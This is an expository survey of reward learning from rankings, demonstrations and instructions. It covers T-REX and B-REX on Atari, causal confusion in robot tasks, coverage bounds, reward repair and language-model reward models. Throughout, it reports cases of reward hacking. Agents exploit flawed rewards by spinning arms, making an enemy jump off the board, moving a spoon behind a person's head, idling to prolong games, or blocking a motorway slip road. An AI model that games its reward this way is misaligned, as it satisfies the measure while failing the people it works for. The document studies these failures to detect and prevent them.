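A car approaching a bag has no time to ask questions, so it is better to ask beforehand. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) calculates the value of asking a question as the reward an assistant can expect after acting on the answer, minus a penalty for asking.

Suppose the car can ask one question before a year of driving, and the answer is always right. Asking whether to stop for a bag saves an average of 0.75 points per bag. Asking about a lone dog saves an average of 0.5 points per dog and 0.5 per bag, because the answer "drive on" would rule out both R3 and R4. The bag question is therefore worth more if the car meets more than two bags for every lone dog.

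Many methods instead choose the question with the highest expected information gain, meaning the one that should reduce uncertainty about the reward the most. The dog question always scores higher on this measure because it splits the four rewards evenly and yields one bit of information, while the bag question yields 0.81 bits. Information gain doesn't depend on how often a scene occurs or whether the answer would change what the car does.

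*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) uses information gain to select a small set of rewards, from which the designer picks the one that leads to the best behaviour. This also reduces the computation needed for inference, since Z(w) only has to cover the rewards in that set. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* uses the same measure to propose the environment in which the designer's next reward should be most informative.

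People also seem to do better when they design a separate reward for each environment. In a study in Hadfield-Menell's thesis, 30 participants used sliders to adjust rewards for five grid maps. When they set a separate reward for each map and the software combined the evidence, they finished sooner, found the task easier and got better results on 100 new maps than when they set one reward for all five.

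Recent results support choosing questions by criteria other than information gain. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) compares ways of choosing questions for a simulated person. To predict preferences with 10% error, the learner needed 958 random questions, 563 chosen for information gain, or 413 chosen to settle cases near the boundary between preferring one option and the other. The paper's explanation is that information gain can favour questions about remote outcomes, where the candidate rewards disagree only because the data hardly constrain them.

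Choosing which demonstrations to request also depends on estimating uncertainty accurately. Bajgar and colleagues compared QVIRL with an older approximation, AVRIL, whose 90% ranges contained the true reward in only 52% of states. When the two methods chose where an expert should demonstrate next, QVIRL improved almost as fast as the accurate posterior, while AVRIL stopped improving after ten requests.

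*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses the same overconfidence in a robot arm. Demonstrators who concentrate on some features neglect others, and a standard posterior treats the neglect as a preference. The paper's method detects the neglected features and erases what the robot had inferred about them, so that the robot's questions focus on those features. In simulation, the learned reward did 13.0% better than with standard questioning after five questions and 11.3% better after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions.

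They then tested the method with 12 people, giving the software the correct list of neglected features. It again learned better rewards, and naming the uncertain feature to participants helped further. But in simulation, when only one feature was uncertain, answers based on that feature alone eventually limited the robot's learning because they didn't show how to weigh it against the others. One participant likewise wasn't "sure how much to prioritize" the named feature.

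### When the intended reward is not a candidate

All of this assumes that the candidates include the intended reward or something close to it. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) objects that methods for tracking uncertainty estimate which candidate is right but never test whether any of them is.

Suppose the engineers gave the car only R1 and R2. Both rewards score driving on above stopping for a lone dog, so a cautious planner has no disagreement to act on, and even worst-case planning lets the car continue. A ranking that puts stopping above driving on would not help either. That ranking has a probability of 27% under both rewards, so the probability of each reward stays at 50%.

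More data may not solve the problem. Hadfield-Menell's thesis analyses a robot that infers a person's preferences from their orders, but whose model leaves out some of the features the person cares about. Such a robot can keep making mistakes no matter how many orders it observes.

The engineers can check how well the best candidate explains what people do. If ten rankings all favour stopping for a lone dog, their joint probability under R1 or R2 is about two in a million, which should make the engineers suspect that the right reward is missing from their candidates. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification* applies this idea to a robot arm, which gives less weight to demonstrations and physical corrections that none of its candidates explains well. In an earlier test, *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), the robot drew fewer wrong conclusions from corrections about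 things outside its model and still learned from relevant ones, but it did not discover which feature was missing. The check also needs input about the missing feature, so recordings without a lone dog would never trigger it.

Another reply is to give the robot less processed information. The LavaLand robot with 50 raw numbers per square had no feature for lava, but lava produced unusual readings. The candidate rewards scored those readings differently, which gave the robot a reason to avoid something its designer had never named. The approach still depends on the form of the reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of the three would express what Alice wants.

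A longer list of candidates may not be enough if the designer misunderstands the robot. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) proves that in some cases, every reward that produces the right behaviour in the world the designer imagines can produce the wrong behaviour in the real one. For instance, a passenger who overestimates the car's brakes might expect it to keep up its speed and still stop for any dog, which no reward can make it do. The paper proposes that a robot should meet the person's expectations where possible and recognise when it can't.

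## Atari games and simulated robots: rewards that fit the rankings and still mislead

The grid worlds had only a few named features, so researchers could work out which rewards fitted the data. In Atari games and robot simulations, the reward is usually a neural network that takes raw images or dozens of sensor readings as input, and nobody can list all the networks that would fit. In practice, researchers test a learned reward by training an agent on it and observing what the agent does. T-REX, the ranking method from 2019, often passed this test with very little data.

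### Learning from twelve bad games

For each of eight Atari games, Brown and colleagues gave T-REX 12 recordings of full games played by partly trained programs. They ranked the recordings by the real score, which gives 66 pairs, and hid the score and the number of lives from the reward network.

Sixty-six labels are very few for a neural network, so T-REX cuts the recordings into clips of 50 to 100 frames. It takes one clip from each of two games and labels the one from the better game as better. Some of these labels are wrong, because a bad game can contain a good moment, but the method yields 6,000 training pairs. The clip from the better game never starts earlier than the other clip, which encourages the network to give higher rewards as a game progresses. Enduro, a racing game, requires whole games instead of clips. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trains an agent for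 50 million frames using only the learned reward.

The table also includes B-REX, the 2020 Bayesian version. Brown and colleagues tested it on five of the games with the same recordings. They trained one player on the reward averaged over the posterior and another on the most probable (MAP) reward.

| Game | Best recording | T-REX | B-REX, average | B-REX, MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 5,505 | 5,870 |
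| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 391 | 393 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 488 | 135 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | – | – |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | – | – |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | – | – |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 735 | 606 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,119 | 961 |

T-REX beat the best recording in seven of the eight games and more than doubled that recording's score in four. These figures slightly overstate the method's performance, because each is the best of three training runs, and picking the best run requires knowing the real score.

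A high score is also weak evidence that the learned reward is right. In Q*bert, the reward predicted the scores of unseen games poorly, yet the player scored 40 times as much as the best recording. It had found a repeatable way to make an enemy called Coily jump off the edge of the board, a trick that appeared in none of the recordings.

In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games that nobody clearly won. Every recorded player had lost, and the better ones had presumably lost more slowly, so longer games tended to be better ones in the data. T-REX scored nothing on Hero, in which the player finds a way through a maze while blowing up walls and rescuing people. It also failed at two other maze games, Montezuma's Revenge and Ms Pacman, when it learned from recordings of human novices. With the same kind of recordings, it beat the best novice at Q*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball.

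Results with simulated robots were similarly uneven. A two-legged robot called HalfCheetah ran 46.9 units after learning from nine recordings, the best of which covered 12.5. It ran 199 units when trained on the true reward. A four-legged robot called Ant ran only 7.3 units, although its best recording covered 54.6.

T-REX could work with imperfect rankings. When Brown and colleagues swapped neighbouring recordings in the ranking for a one-legged robot, performance held up until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. They also paid online workers to compare the Atari recordings and used the majority of six votes for each pair. The majority agreed with the real scores on 88% of pairs in Breakout but only 59% in Enduro. T-REX still beat the best recording in five of the eight games, though its Enduro score fell from 587 to almost zero. In Beam Rider, where the majority was right on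 only 63% of pairs, it did slightly better than with perfect labels.

### Using the posterior to catch exploits

T-REX returns one reward, with no warning when that reward is wrong. B-REX provides some warning by sampling many rewards that could explain the rankings. It trains a network to summarise each screen in 64 numbers, then freezes the network and treats the reward as a weighted sum of those numbers. The ranking likelihood gives a posterior over the weights, from which Brown and colleagues drew 200,000 candidate rewards. After measuring a policy's average total for each of the 64 numbers, they could calculate its average total reward under every candidate with one matrix multiplication.

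They summarised these totals with the average and a cautious bound that only 5% of the candidates fall below. A policy that exploits a mistake in the reward should have a high average and a low bound, because the candidates give it widely different totals.

To test this, they wrote a policy for Beam Rider that does nothing. It scored no points but survived for 99,994 steps, until the game software timed out. The table compares this policy with a partly trained player, and makes the same comparison for Breakout, where it also includes B-REX's own player.

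| Game and policy | Predicted average | Cautious bound | Real score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, partly trained | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider, does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557 | 0 |
| Breakout, partly trained | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 |
| Breakout, B-REX's MAP player | 98.2 | −370 | 401 |
| Breakout, does nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |

In Beam Rider, the idle policy would have ranked above the partly trained player on the average alone. It earned about a nineteenth as much per step but lasted 34 times as long. The bound made the problem clear.

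The bound worked badly in Breakout. It was lowest for B-REX's own player, which was by far the best. No recording had scored more than 32 points, so the recordings were consistent with a goal of hitting only the lower rows of bricks, and some candidate reward functions heavily penalised a player that reached the upper rows. The idle policy also had a higher bound than the weakest partly trained player, which scored 1.9 points.

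Two more rankings corrected both errors. Brown and colleagues recorded one game by each of the two suspicious policies and ranked the MAP player's game above all the original recordings and the idle game below them. The MAP player's bound rose to 289 and the idle policy's fell to −13.5. The bound could not be used to determine whether a policy had found a new exploit or learned a new skill, but it helped identify two games worth showing to a person.

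The choice of reward from the posterior also affected how well the agents played. In Enduro, an agent trained on the posterior's average reward scored more than three times as high as one trained on the most probable reward.

### Accurate rankings, failing robots

Researchers usually check a reward model by holding back some rankings and testing how many of them it predicts correctly. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed that a good result on this check can mean little. Causal confusion is the mistake of relying on something that accompanies a cause instead of the cause itself.

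The three main tasks were Reacher, where a two-jointed arm has to touch a target; Feeding, where a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth; and Itch Scratching, where a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm. The researchers made recordings by mixing random actions into an expert policy's behaviour, much as D-REX does, and ranked every pair by true reward. The largest dataset had 324 recordings, which gave 52,326 rankings. They tested the reward model on another 1,770 rankings, from recordings it had never seen.

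| Task | Test rankings predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards were higher for the bad policies than for the good ones, so a better reinforcement learning algorithm would not have favoured the successful behaviour. In Reacher, the failing policy scored 45.0 under the learned reward, while the policy trained on the true reward scored 3.4.

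The Feeding robot moved the spoon past the person's mouth and behind their head. In almost all the recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. Let x be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth, with negative values behind it. The true reward depends on −|x|, and the learned one behaved more like −x. These expressions are equal when x is positive, so ranking two approaches from the front can't distinguish them. At 20 centimetres behind the mouth, −|x| is −20 and −x is +20. Positions behind the mouth, which the data mostly lacked, have the same role here as the lone dog in the driving example.

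The Reacher arm folded up and spun. Joint speed has no direct effect on the true reward, but in the recordings it was slightly higher in good states, so the reward model gave a small bonus for speed. None of the recordings contained very fast spinning, and the arm could make the bonus large by spinning fast enough.

Reacher's reward model also received the joint angles and the position of the target, neither of which affects the true reward once the distance to the target is known. When Tien and colleagues removed these irrelevant inputs, performance improved dramatically, and it declined almost linearly as they restored more of them. Removing irrelevant inputs did not help in Feeding, because the misleading input there was the distance to the mouth, which the robot needs.

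More rankings from the same source helped much more in Feeding than in the other two tasks. As the number of rankings rose from 780 to 7,140 and then 52,326, success rose from 6% to 44% and then 60% in Feeding, from 0% to 0.3% and then 1.3% in Itch Scratching, and from 4% to 5% and then 10% in Reacher. Larger reward networks also helped in Feeding but not consistently in Reacher.

Several other changes made the problem worse:

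- **Mistaken labels.** When simulated labellers made random mistakes, which affected fewer than 3% of the labels, policies got much worse while test accuracy stayed high. One reward model with 99.5% accuracy on held-back rankings led to worse behaviour than another with 98.5%.
- **Hidden causes.** When the reward model could not observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. It succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% for a reward model that could see the food. A robot trained on the true reward did well even though it could not see the food either.
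- **Complicated causes.** Scratching requires contact in the right place, some movement since the last contact and limited force. The reward model had all these measurements but did not learn to combine them. Adding a single input that recorded whether the robot had scratched improved performance greatly.

HalfCheetah was an exception. With 7,140 or more rankings, its learned reward scored the good policy at least about as high as the learned policy. Tien and colleagues attribute this to HalfCheetah's simple true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed, one of the inputs. The robots that T-REX taught to run had similarly simple goals, so its success with them is consistent with the failures in Feeding and Itch Scratching.

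### How optimisation moves the agent out of the data

A reward model is usually accurate on states like those in its training data. On other states, its predictions may be too high or too low. The agent searches for states with high predicted reward, so it finds the overestimates and ignores the underestimates.

For example, suppose 100 unfamiliar states are all truly worth 0, and the model's errors about them are random with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of its 100 estimates will be about 2.5 on average. An agent that can reach any of these states will usually choose the one with the highest estimate over a familiar state that is really worth 2.

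Tien and colleagues measured this movement by training a classifier to distinguish the states in the recordings from those the robot visited afterwards. They used its output to estimate the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two sets of states differ. Hiding the food in Feeding raised the divergence from 4.7 to 45.7. The irrelevant inputs raised it from 8.6 to 18.7 in Itch Scratching but lowered it from 7.0 to 4.7 in Feeding, so the divergence doesn't rise with every failure.

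They also measured the distance between learned rewards and the true one, where 0 means they are equivalent. On the recorded states, a larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one (0.210 against 0.233). A researcher who looked only at those states would have chosen the larger network, even though it was further from the true reward on the states that agents visited during training (0.707 against 0.598).

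Tien and colleagues tried to prevent the failure by penalising the agent for leaving the data. They subtracted a penalty based on their classifier, and performance got even worse. The classifier also made errors in unfamiliar states, which the agent could exploit. They suggest that other penalties might work.

They also tried collecting new data. After each round of training, they recorded ten trajectories, ranked them against the old ones and one another, and updated the reward and the policy. After 50 rounds, the reward model still predicted rankings well and the robot still performed poorly. They call this test preliminary, but it is evidence that new rankings from unfamiliar states do not always correct the reward quickly.

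A later paper, *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024), calls the problem reward confusion and distinguishes it from goal misgeneralisation, a related failure in which agents learn the wrong goal even though the reward is correct throughout training. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always on the right during training, so agents could learn to run right instead of going for the coin. Fixing the reward therefore removes only one way that a gap in the data can produce the wrong goal.

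### When a low training error is enough

Theory explains why the usual accuracy test can fail. Suppose a car can either wait (state A), which is worth 0 points, or drive on towards a dog (state B), which is worth −10. The learned reward is right about A but gives B +1, an error of 11 points, so it ranks B above A. If B makes up one in 10,000 of the training states, the mean squared error is only 11² / 10,000, or about 0.012.

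A car with this reward always chooses B and loses ten points every time. If B were 100 times rarer in the data, the training error would be 100 times smaller, but the car would drive just as badly. For any error limit the engineers set, however small, there is some dataset on which this reward would meet it.

A low training error can guarantee that the car chooses correctly if the data include B often enough. If the learned reward is right about A, the car can choose wrongly only when the error in B is at least ten points. If p is the share of training states in B, a mean squared error below 100p rules that out. With half the data in B, a mean squared error of 49 is low enough. With one state in 10,000 in B, it has to be below 0.01. If B never appears in the data, even a training error of zero doesn't guarantee the right choice.

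*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) gives a general bound with the same two ingredients: the reward model's error on its training data, and a coefficient that measures how far the policy has moved away from that data. A simple version follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

|average error under the policy| ≤ √C × √(mean squared training error).

C is the average, over the training data, of the squared ratio of how often the policy visits a state to how often the training data contain it. In the example, the policy visits only B, so C is 10,000 and its square root is 100. Multiplying 100 by 0.11, the square root of the training error, gives 11, which is exactly the error that the car encounters. The bound requires the training data to include every state the policy visits, because otherwise C is infinite.

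A test of ranking accuracy has the same weakness. If one trip in 1,000 includes a lone dog, about 0.2% of random pairs contain such a trip. A reward that ranks all of those pairs wrongly can still be 99.8% accurate.

A cleverer learning algorithm cannot always avoid this. For any learner, *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves that there is some true reward for which the policy's shortfall is of the order

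√(Cε) + R √(C log|F| / N).

Here C again measures coverage, ε is the error of the best available candidate, R is the largest possible reward, |F| is the number of candidates and N is the number of labels. If worse coverage raises C a hundredfold, the learner needs 100 times as many labels to keep the second term the same. Extra labels don't reduce the first term. This is a worst case, and a learner whose candidates suit the task may do much better, as T-REX did in Breakout.

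The remaining option is to choose carefully which examples to label. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) bounds the shortfall by a similar product. The error on labelled examples shrinks as labels accumulate, but the coverage factor can be arbitrarily large, so the paper's method selects examples for labelling that keep the worst-case coverage factor low.

### Training a second agent on the same reward

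Many researchers train the reward model and the agent together, collecting new rankings as the agent improves. The agent can end up behaving well even if the reward is wrong. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested for this by freezing the finished reward and training a new agent on it from scratch.

They used HalfCheetah, a task on which T-REX had succeeded. They varied how long the first agent practised between rounds of data collection and kept the number of rankings the same. With more practice, the first agent ran better, but new agents trained on the finished reward ran worse. Each setting had ten learned rewards, with five new agents trained on each, so the reversal is unlikely to come from one unlucky run.

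McKinney and colleagues suggest that the rankings include too few early, clumsy attempts at running. If the first agent practises a lot, it soon runs well, so most of the rankings compare one good run with another. A new agent starts by falling over and flailing, and the reward model has had few examples to learn from about which kind of flailing is closer to running. The first agent didn't need this information at the end of training because it could already run.

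The errors are visible in a simpler world with two rooms, where an agent earns points for staying in the inner room. The first agent mostly stayed there, so few rankings involved the outer room. A single neural network sometimes gave states in the outer room a higher reward than any state in the data. Some new agents did much better than the first one, but almost as many did much worse, scoring close to zero.

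Averaging five reward networks solved the problem in this world. The networks had different errors in the outer room, so averaging lowered the false peaks, and every new agent did at least as well as the first. The first agents performed about the same with one network or five, so a researcher who watched only them would have seen no reason to use five. McKinney and colleagues warn that averaging may not work as well in larger tasks. In their simpler worlds, varying the amount of practice had no significant effect.

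Even a reward that is perfect for the first agent may be wrong for a second one that discounts the future differently. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that methods which cannot detect potential shaping cannot guarantee the right behaviour under a new discount factor, except in worlds where the agent never has to choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. Suppose the learned reward includes the shaping term γ₁b(s′) − b(s), and the second agent uses γ₂. We can rewrite the term as

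γ₁b(s′) − b(s) = [γ₂b(s′) − b(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)b(s′).

The part in square brackets is harmless for the second agent, but the rest is a real bonus or penalty for entering s′. With discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98 and a potential of 1,000 at s′, that bonus or penalty is ten points per visit. The rankings may put no limit on the potential, so a tiny change in the discount factor can have a large effect.

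### Repairing a hand-written reward

Learning everything from rankings ignores what designers already know. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from a reward that somebody wrote by hand and use rankings to correct it. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, adds a learned correction g to the hand-written reward:

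R_new(s, a, s′) = R_written(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′).

The correction g starts at zero. In each round, the software trains a policy on the current reward and pairs its trajectories with those of a reference policy, such as an older controller or an imitation of human behaviour. People rank the two trajectories in each pair, and the software uses the rankings to update g. Many of the rankings therefore concern behaviour that exploits the current reward. Tien and colleagues also collected rankings of new behaviour, but they learned the entire reward from rankings.

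A wrong ranking can usually be corrected in more than one way. Suppose a designer wrote R1, the reward that doesn't account for dogs, and in simulation the car drives on when it meets a lone dog. The reference policy stops, and people rank its trip higher, but R1 gives 0 for driving on and −1 for stopping. The software could raise the reward for stopping above 0 or lower the reward for driving on below −1. With the first correction, the car could earn reward by looking for dogs to stop in front of.

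Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues favour the second correction. Besides the usual ranking loss, they penalise any change to the preferred trajectory's reward when the hand-written reward ranks a pair wrongly. When it ranks a pair correctly, they penalise changes to either trajectory's reward. They assume that hand-written rewards are mostly right and tend to be too high when they are wrong. The penalties shrink over the rounds, so the rankings can eventually outweigh this assumption.

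They tested the method on four tasks in which the hand-written reward leads to bad behaviour:

| Task | Fault in the hand-written reward | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic policy | Leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict lockdowns when few people are infected |
| Insulin dosing | Puts the cost of treatment first | Sacrifices the patient's health to save money |
| Motorway traffic | Rewards average speed | Blocks the slip road so that no one can join |
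| Watering tomatoes | Counts tomatoes that only look watered | Stands at a sprinkler that makes them look watered |

After two updates, the repaired reward led to better policies than any competing method in three of the tasks and equalled the best competitor in the traffic task. By the end, it matched or beat every competitor in every task, and its policies were better than the reference policies. Several competitors improved and then got worse as more rankings arrived. The method also worked with a randomly initialised reference policy, so it does not depend on a good one.

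The method's loss and its way of choosing comparisons both mattered. With the ordinary ranking loss, performance was lower and less stable in every task. When the researchers used their loss in other repair methods that chose comparisons differently, those methods needed more rankings than theirs in every task except traffic.

McKinney and colleagues recommend testing a reward by training new agents on it, and new agents trained on the repaired rewards also did well. Longer training was harmless in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but in insulin dosing it eventually led to worse treatment, so the repaired reward for that task must still have contained some exploitable error.

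The rankings came from simulated noisy labellers who knew the true reward, and each result is an average of only three runs. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that the repaired reward will eventually give a policy at least as good as the reference, but the proof assumes unlimited data and error-free labels. The method also needs an environment where the agent can make mistakes.

### Reward models for language models

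Chatbot developers have the same problem with reward models trained on ranked responses, although they can generate new responses to rank far more easily than a car company can record lone dogs. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trained stronger reward models on labels from weaker ones, then tested them on preference datasets they had not seen. Gains on the original dataset did not reliably carry over. A Qwen model trained on the HelpSteer3 dataset improved there and did well on a second dataset, but did worse than its weaker teacher on Anthropic's rankings of helpful responses. Some ambiguity also remains for responses that the data do cover. People often disagree about which response is better, so some reward models predict both an average score and a spread for each response. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that rankings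 alone cannot determine these two numbers, because doubling every average and every spread leaves all the predicted choices the same. Under the paper's assumptions, both can be determined by adding two labels per response, which record whether it clears a low bar and a high bar. The labels improved the reward models and the chatbots trained on them across four datasets, but they only determine scores for the kinds of responses that have been labelled.

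## A robot arm and a laptop: asking people which features matter

A robot arm has to carry a cup of coffee across a table, past a laptop and a person. Someone teaches it by guiding the arm by hand along a path that swings wide of the laptop and passes close to the person. That path would make sense if the teacher wanted to protect the laptop, keep the cup near the person, or do both, or if the teacher liked curved paths.

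Two recent methods supplement demonstrations with other information from people. Masked IRL uses an instruction in words to work out which features matter. In Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying, the robot identifies a feature that the teacher may have neglected and asks about it. Both methods learn from demonstrations instead of rankings, but a co-occurring or missing feature causes the same problem in both kinds of data.

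### A mask over the state

In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) describe each state of the coffee task with 19 numbers. Three give the robot hand's position, nine its rotation, three the person's position, three the laptop's position, and one the table's height.

A language model, GPT-4o, reads an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and labels each number 1 if it matters for that instruction and 0 if it doesn't. This list of labels is the mask, m. During training, the software adds random noise to the irrelevant numbers, one at a time, and penalises any change in the reward:

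L_mask = average over demonstrations of Σₛ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)|

Here ℓ is the instruction, s is a state in the demonstration, and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the same state with a random amount between 0 and 1 added to its j-th number. The factor 1 − mⱼ removes the penalty for numbers that matter. The full loss is L_IRL + λL_mask, where L_IRL measures how poorly the reward explains the demonstrations and λ sets the weight of the mask penalty.

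If the reward is a weighted sum of the 19 numbers, adding noise to number j changes the reward by wⱼ times the noise, so the average penalty is |wⱼ|/2 per state. The mask then works like the rules that favour small weights, except that it shrinks only the weights on numbers labelled 0. The choice among rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well therefore depends on what the person said.

Instructions are often vague, so a second model, GPT-5, first tries to complete them by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. If the person says only "Stay away" and the demonstrated path bends around the laptop, the model can return "Stay away from the laptop".

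### How well the masks worked

The simulated people cared about up to five features: the distances to the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and the tilt of the cup. Each feature could be good, bad or irrelevant, which gives 3⁵ = 243 possible preferences, or 242 without the one in which nothing matters. The researchers trained the reward on 40 of these preferences and fine-tuned it on 30 others. They then measured how often it gave the better of two new trajectories the higher score.

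Masked IRL did up to 15% better on this measure than an earlier method that gives the instruction to the reward network but has no mask, and it needed up to 4.7 times less data. Its advantage over deleting the irrelevant numbers was smaller with perfect masks, when deletion needed at most a third more demonstrations. With the language model's imperfect masks, deletion did poorly, especially as the number of demonstrations grew, while Masked IRL still beat the method without a mask. If a mask wrongly marks a number as irrelevant, deletion prevents the network from learning from it, whereas Masked IRL's penalty still lets the network use it to some extent if the demonstrations show that it matters.

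For six simple preferences, Hwang and colleagues also checked the masks themselves. In the table, precision is the share of numbers labelled 1 that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant numbers that were labelled 1.

| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 78.9% | 100% |
| Vague | 53.1% | 91.0% |
| Vague, then completed by GPT-5 | 70.5% | 88.2% |

Low precision means the reward can still depend on irrelevant things. Low recall is more dangerous, because training suppresses something that matters. The paper describes the completed instructions as better on every measure, but their recall was slightly lower, by an amount within the margin of error.

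GPT-5 recovered the intended instruction 76.4% of the time. On new preferences, Masked IRL with completed instructions had a win rate 21.4% higher than the unmasked method with vague instructions. The researchers trained on the most accurate of five rounds of completions, so a single round would probably give a somewhat smaller gain.

For the tests on a real arm, two experts gave 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences. The tests measured regret, the gap in true reward between the trajectory the robot chose and the best one available. Compared with the unmasked method, regret was 59.4% lower with perfect masks and 44.8% lower with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's mistakes therefore left about a third more regret than perfect masks did.

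### An instruction that mentions only people

Suppose an instructor tells the car to stop for pedestrians, and every recording shows a person with dogs. The language model labels the human feature 1 and the dog feature 0. Without a mask, the rule of smallest weights would split the penalty evenly, (−½, −½), and the car would stop for a lone dog. The mask pushes the dog's weight to zero, so the whole penalty goes to the human, (−1, 0). This is R1, the reward that ignores dogs, so the instruction has made the car more dangerous even though it was true and sensible.

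The prompts printed in the paper suggest this would happen. They ask whether the robot needs to consider each number, given the instruction. The sample answer for instructions about staying close to the table or keeping the cup upright has zeros for the person's three coordinates and the laptop's three. A reward trained with that mask should hardly change if the arm passes next to someone's head.

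Hwang and colleagues warn that masks can be inaccurate when instructions are ambiguous or nuanced. "Stop for pedestrians" is neither, and the mask matches it, but the instruction is incomplete. In their experiments with vague instructions, only one feature mattered at a time, so no instruction could mention one important feature and omit another.

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that people often leave out what seems obvious. An instructor may not mention dogs because nobody would want to hit one, so a mask that treats unmentioned features as irrelevant would wrongly ignore dogs.

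In MIT AeroAstro's *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details*, Minyoung Hwang presents the method as useful for someone who "doesn't want to spell out all the details of a task". That is fair when the demonstration supplies the missing detail, as a path bending around a laptop does. But a demonstration can also leave the detail unclear, as when a car stops for a person with dogs and the stop doesn't show which of them it was for.

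A vaguer instruction might do better here. If the instructor said only "Stop", GPT-5 would compare the recording with a car that drove straight on, and find both a person and dogs in front of the car that stopped. It is prompted to return two instructions when a demonstration avoids two objects, so it could produce one about the person and one about the dogs.

Recordings of lone dogs could also correct a wrong mask, but only if λ is small enough. For a linear reward learned from rankings, with one relevant state per trip and both losses averaged over the dataset, how small depends on q, the share of rankings that concern a lone dog. Once the human's weight accounts for the other rankings, moving the dog's weight slightly below zero reduces the ranking loss at a rate of q/2 and increases the masking loss at a rate of λ/2, so the weight stays at zero unless q is larger than λ. With λ = 0.01,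 lone dogs would have to appear in more than 1% of the rankings. Hwang and colleagues used λ = 10 in simulation and 1 on the robot. Their network and main loss are different, so this threshold doesn't carry over, but a soft penalty can have the same effect as deleting the feature.

### Reasons attached to rankings

People can also explain each ranking as they make it. Hwang (a different Hwang), Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, on a problem much like the dog example. A simulated arm had to handle the larger of two cubes. In any one training task, the larger cube was always the same colour, so size and colour were perfectly correlated. The test swapped the colours.

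The ReCouPLe method turns each trajectory and each reason into a list of numbers. It splits the trajectory's list into a part that points in the same direction as the reason and a part at right angles to it, and uses only the first part to explain the ranking. In the stricter version, training also pushes the two trajectories towards equal reward on the second part, so that a choice the person made by size doesn't raise the reward for a colour.

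When the task was to pick up the larger cube, an ordinary ranking method got 98% of comparisons right with the familiar colours and 54% after the swap, close to guessing. ReCouPLe, trained on two tasks with the reason "the cube is larger", got 82% after the swap. With camera images instead of exact positions, the ordinary method fell to 17%, so it was mostly choosing by colour. ReCouPLe got 71% with camera images.

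The researchers also varied the number of rankings from 200 to 2,000 per task. With more rankings, methods without ReCouPLe's split improved only slightly, while ReCouPLe rose to 91%. When only a quarter of the rankings came with reasons, accuracy after the swap was still 78%.

These reasons came from software and were always correct. The paper acknowledges that real ones may be noisy or costly to collect. For the dogs, the bigger worry is an incomplete reason, which would resolve the ambiguity in favour of the features people mention. A passenger might truthfully say they prefer the trip that stopped "because there was a pedestrian", and the strict version of ReCouPLe would then push the dog's contribution towards zero, as the mask does.

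### Finding the feature that a teacher neglected

Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying searches for features that a teacher may have left out, such as the distance to the laptop when the teacher is concentrating on keeping the cup upright. Merker and colleagues tested the method with 12 people.

The method gives each feature its own attention level:

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ)).

Here φᵢ(τ) is the total of feature i over the trajectory, θᵢ is its weight in the intended reward, and βᵢ is how carefully the teacher attended to that feature. The usual model has a single β for all features.

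If βᵢ is zero, the term βᵢθᵢφᵢ(τ) is zero for every trajectory, so all values of θᵢ give the demonstrations the same probability, and collecting more demonstrations can't recover the weight. The term is also zero when θᵢ is zero, so demonstrations can't distinguish a teacher who forgot about the laptop from one who doesn't care about it. Even when βᵢ isn't zero, the probability depends only on the product βᵢθᵢ, as with β in the ranking likelihood.

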